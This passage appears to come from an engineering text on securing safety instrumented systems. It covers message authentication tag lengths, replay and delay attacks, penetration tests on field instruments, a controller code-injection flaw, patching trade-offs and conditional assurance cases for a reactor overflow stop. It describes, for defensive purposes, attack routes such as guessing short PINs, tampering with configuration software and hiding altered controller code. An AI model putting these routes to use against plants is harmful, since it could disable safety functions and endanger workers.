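Some stop paths have to use a network. Doebbert and colleagues mention devices that move between radio cells and cannot be isolated behind a fence. A checksum does not protect messages on these paths from forgery, because a forger can calculate it too. A message authentication code, or tag, prevents this by requiring a secret key.

The sender and the receiver both hold the key. The sender feeds the key, the message and a counter into a cipher, and attaches part of the result as the tag. The receiver repeats the calculation and rejects the message if the two tags differ. A forger without the key can do little better than guess the tag.

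Doebbert and colleagues bound the probability of a successful forgery as follows:

P(forgery) < q / 2^τ + σ² / 2ⁿ

Here q is the number of forged messages the attacker may try (not the q that stood for a disabled stop), τ is the tag length in bits, σ is the number of data blocks the cipher has processed, and n is the block size, which is 128 bits for the AES cipher. The first term is the chance of guessing the tag, and the second allows for weaknesses that build up as the cipher processes more data.

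If an attacker gets three tries before the receiver cuts the connection, the probability of guessing a valid tag is 7 × 10⁻¹⁰ for a 32-bit tag and 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ for a 64-bit tag. For a 16-bit tag it is 4.6 × 10⁻⁵, which exceeds the US government limit used here of one in 100,000 for all attempts in a minute.

The test is harder if the receiver never cuts the connection. An attacker who sends 1,000 forged messages a second for 20 years makes about 6.3 × 10¹¹ tries. Dividing that by 2⁶⁴ (1.8 × 10¹⁹) gives 3.4 × 10⁻⁸. The second term, about 10⁻¹⁵, is negligible. The radio system in the paper sends at most about 600 messages a second, so it could not carry the assumed rate. The same attacker would need about 50 days on average to forge a message with a 32-bit tag, and about a minute with a 16-bit one.

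Unlike λDU, this number holds against an attacker who chooses every message and when to send it, as long as AES has no serious unpublished weakness. It can therefore go into a safety file as a claim about an attacker, but it covers only guessing. Doebbert and colleagues list two attacks that bypass the tag: stealing the key and taking over a device that holds it. Either lets the attacker send any message with a valid tag. If the chance of one of these over the plant's life is 1%, it is nearly 300,000 times the chance of a lucky guess, and a longer tag would barely change the combined chance. Doebbert and colleagues also think attackers are more likely to target devices they can reach remotely, such as the radio's base station, than the radio messages.

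A lucky guess also helps an attacker who wants to force a stop more than one who wants to block a stop. A single forged message that reports a high level may be enough to force a stop. A single forged message that reports a normal level will not block one, because the true messages keep arriving every few milliseconds, so the attacker would have to suppress them and forge a continuous series of replacements.

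### Fresh messages

A valid tag shows who wrote a message but not when. An attacker could record a day of genuine messages that report a normal level and replay them while the vessel fills. The counter prevents this because the receiver rejects any message whose counter is not higher than the last one it accepted. The receiver has to store that value through a power cut, or the old recordings become usable again.

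A counter alone does not stop an attacker from delaying messages. Suppose the sensor reports every 5 milliseconds and the receiver stops the plant after 15 milliseconds of silence. An attacker who can intercept the messages could store them and release one every 10 milliseconds, each with a valid tag and the correct counter. The receiver would never time out, but after ten minutes it would be acting on a reading that was five minutes old, and the reactor could overflow in that time.

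To prevent an attacker from passing off old sensor messages as current, the receiver can send the sensor a random number and require it back in an authenticated message within a deadline. Only the sensor can answer, and the receiver measures the deadline on its own clock. This method cannot work across a one-way link because it needs traffic in both directions. The alternative is to put the time in every message, but then the stop depends on the sensor's and receiver's clocks agreeing. If both take their time from the same server, an attacker who controls the server can shift them.

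### What authentication costs

Doebbert and colleagues do not report a measured delay for the cipher calculation. In their system, a message may take up to 5 milliseconds, including two repeats. A few extra milliseconds hardly matter on a reactor that takes minutes to overflow, but on the machine with the rotating blade they add to the time in which a worker can reach the blade.

Space is a tighter limit. The larger messages in the system carry 14 bytes of data, and a 64-bit tag would take eight of them. The smaller ones, meant for simple switches, carry one or two bytes, so even a 32-bit tag does not fit. The system therefore uses a tag of four or even three bytes, shorter than usually recommended, and limits the number of tries.

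Key management needs more attention than the cipher. A new sensor shares no secret with the radio system when it joins, so anyone listening can read everything the two send while connecting. Doebbert and colleagues suggest passing the key over a very short-range radio link, which requires extra hardware. Someone also has to issue a new key when a failed sensor is replaced, even at night. If that is difficult, the crew will be tempted to give every sensor the same key. Anyone who extracted that key from a discarded sensor could then forge messages from all three sensors in a 2oo3 group, and the voting would not stop the attack.

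Doebbert and colleagues recommend that repeated wrong tags should put the system into its safe state. If the receiver shuts down after three wrong tags and the crew restarts it every day for 20 years, an attacker gets about 22,000 tries, and the probability of forging even a 32-bit tag is only about 5 × 10⁻⁶. However, anyone who can send three bad messages can then force a stop. This adds little risk on a radio link, where a jammer can already do the same, but on a wired network it can be a new and easy way to shut the plant down. Allowing ten tries instead of three would tolerate more interference and still keep the probability of forging a 32-bit tag at about 2 × 10⁻⁹ before each shutdown.

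Authentication can fail without any attacker, through an expired key, a lost counter or a mistake during maintenance. The safest design for the reactor is for the logic solver to keep the inlet open only while it receives fresh, authenticated messages that report a normal level. A stop then needs no valid message, so an authentication failure stops the plant unnecessarily, which is expensive but does not flood the vessel. If the valve instead closed only on an authenticated stop command, an expired key could block the stop. Neither design is safe for a coolant valve, where closing is itself dangerous, and a function that can do that much harm either way is better kept off the network.

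Encryption can invalidate the SIL calculation. Engineers usually assume that noise flips single bits independently and calculate how often the safety checksum would miss the damage. With some forms of encryption, one flipped bit on the radio link scrambles many bits of the decrypted message, so that each is wrong with probability one half and the calculated rate no longer applies. Doebbert and colleagues point to a European railway standard, EN 50159, which assumes this worst case, and they conclude that keeping safety and security separate preserves the existing calculations. For the reactor, the designer could keep the safety checksum inside the authenticated message and calculate how often it would miss errors in completely scrambled data, without counting the errors that the authentication tag would catch.

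## Testing the design and keeping the claim valid

An engineer who has added a hardwired trip to the overflow stop still has to show that the installed equipment works and will keep working. Proof tests find worn parts, but finding an altered program or an exposed setting requires other kinds of tests.

| Test | What it can find | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Proof test | Seized valves, drifting sensors, broken wiring | A program written to behave normally during tests |
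| Partial-stroke test | A valve that will not start to move | A valve that jams further along or leaks when closed |
| Logic comparison | Differences between the running program and an approved copy | Changes outside the program, such as instrument settings |
| Penetration test | Some of the routes an attacker could take | Routes that the testers had no time, access or ideas to find |

### Tests for worn parts

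A plant that cannot stop every few months can run partial-stroke tests between its full proof tests. The shutdown valve closes a little way and reopens, which shows it has not seized. If a monthly partial stroke found 60% of the valve's hidden faults and a yearly full test found the rest, the valve's PFD would be 4.5 × 10⁻³ instead of 1.0 × 10⁻². However, a fault during the test can close the valve completely and trip the plant.

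A programmable positioner on the valve often runs the partial-stroke test and records the result. When SRI International's testers attacked safety instruments from the computer that configures them, they changed partial-stroke settings on some devices and started tests. A record of successful strokes is therefore good evidence about the valve only if nobody has tampered with the device that produced the record.

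The design with a hardwired trip also needs a separate proof test for each path. If a technician raises the level signal past both limits, the valve closes as long as either path works, so a dead relay goes unnoticed. The technician has to hold one path in the "run" state while testing the other.

### Comparing the program with an approved copy

In a logic comparison, an engineer reads the program out of the logic solver and checks it against an approved copy stored elsewhere. Investigators at the Saudi refinery used the copy on the engineering workstation. The attackers had also reached that workstation, so a more careful attacker could have altered both the program and the copy.

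The program an engineer reads from a controller may also differ from the one the controller runs. Some controllers store a readable version of the program alongside the compiled version they run. In 2022 the security firm Claroty reported that an attacker could change only the compiled version on many Rockwell Automation controllers, including GuardLogix safety controllers, so an engineer would still see the approved program. Claroty demonstrated this by changing process variable values, and did not report a test on a working safety function.

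Rockwell responded with a tool that compares the two versions. Rockwell Automation's customer advisory, *Logix Designer Application May Allow Unauthorized Controller Code Injection* (2022), requires the plant to upgrade both the programming software and the controller's firmware first, and the engineer to run the comparison from an uncompromised workstation. The advisory covers an attack through the workstation. According to Rockwell, this attack does not affect a safety program that the plant has locked and protected with a signature.

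Regular comparison limits how long an alteration stays hidden, much as a proof test does for a worn part. In the earlier example, an attacker secretly disables the stop once in 1,000 years and stays hidden for the life of the plant, which gives a q of 0.01. A monthly comparison that always found the change would reduce q to about 4 × 10⁻⁵, and one that found 90% of changes would reduce it to about 10⁻³. The 90% figure is unreliable, though, because an attacker who knows about the comparison will try to change something the comparison does not read. A monthly check also does little against someone who alters the program and raises the level within the same hour.

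### A penetration test on safety instruments

In a penetration test, skilled people attack the system with the owner's permission. SRI International's four assessments for the oil and gas companies are the best-documented example of this testing on safety instruments. Tinnel and Lindqvist report that the testers relied on publicly available product information and examined transmitters, valve positioners, and fire and gas detectors.

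The testers played attackers who had help from an employee at an oil company. The employee could tell them which products the plant used and give them access to the configuration computer, but not to the installed instruments. Vendors helped with the setup, and a safety specialist judged how each successful attack would affect a plant. The testers did not write malicious firmware, attack the computer's Windows operating system or look for flaws in the safety controller. According to *Getting to the HART of the Matter*, a workshop paper on the same project, the group had tested safety controllers in two earlier projects.

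The results differed sharply between two kinds of write protection:

- **Software protection**, such as a password or PIN, failed on every device that relied on it. The codes had four to eight characters, sometimes only digits, and no device locked out a user after wrong guesses. At two guesses a second, a four-digit PIN would last at most 83 minutes.
- **Hardware switches** on the instrument stopped every attack, but only 33% of the sampled devices had one.

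On unprotected devices, the testers could make a transmitter send the safety controller any reading they chose. They could also clear the flag the configuration software uses to detect a change, and wipe the alert logs on some devices.

The testers used these routes on products from several vendors, which is strong evidence that the routes exist. The evidence that the hardware switches protect an instrument is weaker. The testers failed to defeat them from the network, but they had only a few weeks, and nobody tried to reach a switch by hand on an installed instrument. For the reactor, the result supports setting the switch on LT-02 and rejecting a sensor that has only a password.

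Longer testing provides limited assurance. In the earlier calculation, testers needed about 6,000 days without a breach to show that a logic solver would probably withstand 20 days of attack. Two teams working separately can estimate how many weaknesses they have missed. If one finds ten weaknesses, the other finds eight, and four appear on both lists, the estimated total is 10 × 8 / 4, or 20, of which the teams have found 14. The true total is probably higher, because both teams tend to find the easy ones.

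### Why a security claim ages differently

Data on hardware failures usually improve as equipment is used. SINTEF's failure rate for level transmitters is based on 57 failures, and four times as many would roughly halve the uncertainty. A valve that has passed its tests for ten years gives some reason to trust the figure in the safety file, as long as the plant replaces the valve before it wears out.

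Ten years without an incident are much weaker evidence of security, and a single publication can invalidate that evidence. Rockwell issued its advisory in March 2022 and added another product to the list of affected products on 20 April 2026. Any safety file for that product that relied on the earlier list was then out of date, even though nothing in the plant had changed.

In *Security-Informed Safety*, a paper on instruments that contain a microprocessor, Bloomfield, Butler and colleagues expect security to shorten the working life of safety equipment, which plants often plan to keep for decades. They give the example of cryptographic hashes. A hash reduces a file to a short code, so anyone can detect a change to the file by recalculating the code. Researchers keep finding ways to attack older hashes, and eventually someone can produce a different file with the same code. A plant that installed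 a comparison tool based on such a hash may have to replace the tool long before the valve wears out.

*Integrating Functional Safety and Cybersecurity* (2025), a guide from the British standards body BSI, explains that assurance of a safety system is valid only while the system stays the same, but software has to change to stay secure. The usual answer is to freeze the safety system and surround it with security measures that adapt. BSI thinks nobody can fully achieve this, partly because security also restricts how engineers design the safety system itself. This criticism applies to any networked logic solver, but it applies less to the hardwired trip, which has no software to update.

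### Patching against revalidation

When a supplier publishes a fix for the reactor's logic solver, the security team wants to install it at once, but the safety team has validated the old version. IEC 61511 requires the plant to analyse how a change to a safety instrumented system (SIS) could affect safety, and to authorise the change before work begins. Afterwards the crew must retest the stop, usually with the reactor shut down. Bloomfield, Butler and colleagues suspect that safety justification may be too slow for security, for both institutional and technical reasons.

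The plant can roughly compare the risk of installing the fix now with the risk of waiting six months for a planned shutdown. Suppose that one fix in 200 contains a defect that disables the programmable stop, escapes the retest and stays hidden for five months. Without a hardwired trip, the reactor would have about 1.13 × 10⁻⁴ accidents a year while the stop was disabled, so the fix adds an accident probability of about 2.4 × 10⁻⁷. Waiting adds 0.01 times the chance that an intruder uses the unfixed flaw in those six months, since only the dike would remain. The two risks are equal if that chance is about one in 42,000, or one such attack in 21,000 years.

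The earlier estimate of the attack rate, based on one known case, ranged from one attack in 4 million years to one in 18,000 years. It cannot settle whether to patch soon or wait for the planned shutdown, but a published flaw makes an attack more likely, so the comparison favours patching soon. If the reactor has a hardwired trip, both risks fall by a factor of more than 60, and waiting is much easier to defend.

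A plant can narrow the conflict further in several ways:

- **Check whether the flaw matters here.** An owner whose GuardLogix safety program was already locked and signed had less reason to hurry.
- **Block the route first.** Staff can turn the key to the run position, set write-protect switches or disconnect the data link within hours. None of these changes the validated program, although the plant must check that no safety function needs the link.
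- **Try the fix on a spare controller.** Engineers can run every test of the stop on an identical unit, then compare the program before and after the update.
- **Combine the work with a planned shutdown.** The crew can install the fix, run both proof tests and restart once, with the old version ready in case a test fails.
- **Keep the parts that change often outside the logic solver.** A firewall can take a new rule every week without reopening the safety calculation, provided the stop does not depend on messages through it.

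These measures assume that a fix exists. Rockwell lists no long-term correction for its workstation flaw, only protective measures and the comparison tool. Processing Magazine reports that some plants run old controllers that nobody can patch. Without a fix, the plant has to keep the blocking measures in place and monitor them for as long as the controller stays in service.

### Writing the result as an assurance case

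An assurance case is a structured argument that a system meets its requirements. It breaks a main claim into smaller claims, supports each with evidence, and explains why that evidence is enough. For example, a test record showing that a valve closed is evidence that the valve works, and the argument is that the test used the same pressure as a real emergency. The riser valves on the Norwegian platform were not tested at that pressure.

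*Security-Informed Safety* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Stroud, 2013), an earlier paper with the same main title, outlines a case for a device such as a smart sensor or an infusion pump. The top claim, that the installed device delivers its service acceptably, splits into a claim about today and a claim about the future. The first rests on the device's settings, the users' training, the supply chain and an evaluation of a sample device. The second is that the plant will detect events such as component failures and respond to them.

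They then asked how security would alter each part:

| Part of the case | What security adds |
|---|---|
| Environment | A stated attacker, with resources and access |
| Top claim | The device does not help anyone attack it or other systems |
| Supply chain | Nobody has tampered with the delivered device |
| Evidence | Nobody has altered the tools or suppressed their findings |
| Future | The plant handles malicious events, and protections that weaken with time |

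A large part of the original case needed new or expanded claims. The example was only an outline, so it shows where extra work is needed but not how much. The supply-chain row does agree with the SRI tests, though. The testers tampered with the plug-in software that the configuration computer loads for each instrument, and used it to change the settings of 78% of the devices tested. None of the installers had a valid signature that a plant could use to verify the publisher.

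The environment row needs a description that both teams can use. Bloomfield, Butler and colleagues grade attackers from A to E. A grade A attacker has no access and runs other people's programs. A grade E attacker is an expert who builds tools for one target, rehearses on a test installation and influences expert insiders. The refinery's attackers would be at or near E. *Security-Informed Safety* also warns that details of how engineers assessed a device can help a capable attacker, so the plant should control who receives the full case.

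Earlier documents gave principles for a joint case but little help with structuring one. The Safety-Critical Systems Club, a British professional group, therefore offers a framework in *Security Informed Safety* (2025).

### A conditional claim for the overflow stop

The top claim for the Qatar reactor, with the hardwired trip on the existing shutdown valve, could read as follows:

> The overflow stop, including its sensors and valve, fails on about 0.46% of the demands that ordinary faults cause. An intruder who controls the BPCS, the operators' screens, the data link and the programming laptop cannot hold the inlet valve open unless a worn part also fails. Overflow accidents happen less than once in a million years if such intrusions happen less than once in 310 years. This claim holds for two years from signature, as long as conditions 1 to 7 are met.

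| Condition | Who checks it, and how | What reopens the claim |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The level sensors and the valve fail no more often than SINTEF's rates | Reliability engineer, from test records, yearly | Two hidden failures within five years |
| 2. Each path to the valve passes a full test every five months | Instrument technician, one path at a time | A late or failed test |
| 3. The trip has its own sensor and contains nothing programmable | Electrical engineer, against the wiring drawing, yearly and after any work | A replacement part of another model, or a new cable in the cabinet |
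| 4. Intruders cannot reach the valve, cables or cabinets | Site security manager, weekly | A broken lock or a missing key |
| 5. The logic solver runs the approved program | An engineer who does not program it, from a separate computer, monthly | A mismatch, or a published flaw in the controller or the comparison tool |
| 6. The key is in the run position and the write-protect switch on LT-02 is set | Shift supervisor, every shift | Either one found off outside authorised work |
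| 7. Intrusions of this kind happen less than once in 310 years | Plant manager, with security advice, yearly | An unexplained trip, or an attack on a similar plant |

The trigger for condition 1 is based on the failure rates. Two sensors and one valve should together have about one hidden failure in 19 years, so two within a given five years would happen by chance only about 3% of the time. The figures in the claim also depend on one another. The solenoid valve and the relay still have to be added to the calculation. If they raised the PFD from 0.0046 to 0.006, mostly through the solenoid, the limit in condition 7 would tighten from once in 310 years to about once in 560.

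The plant can sometimes keep the reactor running while it reopens the claim. If a new flaw in the logic solver is published, the hardwired trip still protects the vessel, and the plant can plan its patch. A mismatch in the program is more serious because an intruder may already be inside. The chance of an accident would then be up to 1.5 × 10⁻⁴, about 150 times what the target allows in a whole year, so the plant should shut down and investigate. A fault in the trip itself leaves the reactor with only the programmable stop, so the plant should shut down or station someone at a gauge and a hand valve until the crew repairs the trip.

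Unexplained trips belong on the list because a fault and an attack can look the same. BSI advises staff to consider both from the start, rather than suspecting an attack only after ruling out everything else. The refinery's engineers did not do this after the June shutdown.

### Is a conditional claim too weak?

A regulator or an insurer might object that this claim doesn't answer their question, because a regulator wants to know whether the plant is safe and an insurer needs a figure to set a premium. The owner could also use any of the seven conditions as an excuse after an accident. If each condition held 99% of the time, independently of the others, all seven would hold together about 93% of the time, and the claim would not cover the plant for about 25 days a year.

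The usual reply is that a plain "SIL 2" also has conditions that the certificate doesn't state. The PFD already depends on an assumed test interval, an assumed failure rate and competent repairs. Donnelly and colleagues point out that proof testing cannot prove a rate such as one failure in 25 years, so SIL claims rest partly on trust and assumptions. They propose that certification bodies also report the uncertainty. Similarly, *Security-informed safety*, from the UK's National Protective Security Authority (NPSA), calls a safety case that ignores security incomplete and unconvincing.

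Written conditions also give outsiders something to check. An inspector cannot observe a PFD of 0.0046 but can look at the key, ask for last month's comparison and read the date of the last test. At the refinery, such a visit would have revealed that the keys had been left in the wrong position. An insurer can write the same conditions into the policy, as insurers already do with sprinklers and alarms, and charge more when a plant fails to meet them. Regulators and insurers have begun to ask how plants manage cyber risks, according to Sananda's article in Processing Magazine.

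The reply works for the first six conditions, which somebody can inspect, but no inspector can confirm condition 7 because it is a judgement about strangers. The engineer can only make that judgement easier to accept, as the hardwired trip does. To answer the objection about excuses, the contract or permit should keep the owner responsible for keeping the conditions true, so that a key left in the wrong position counts as the owner's failure and not as a defence.
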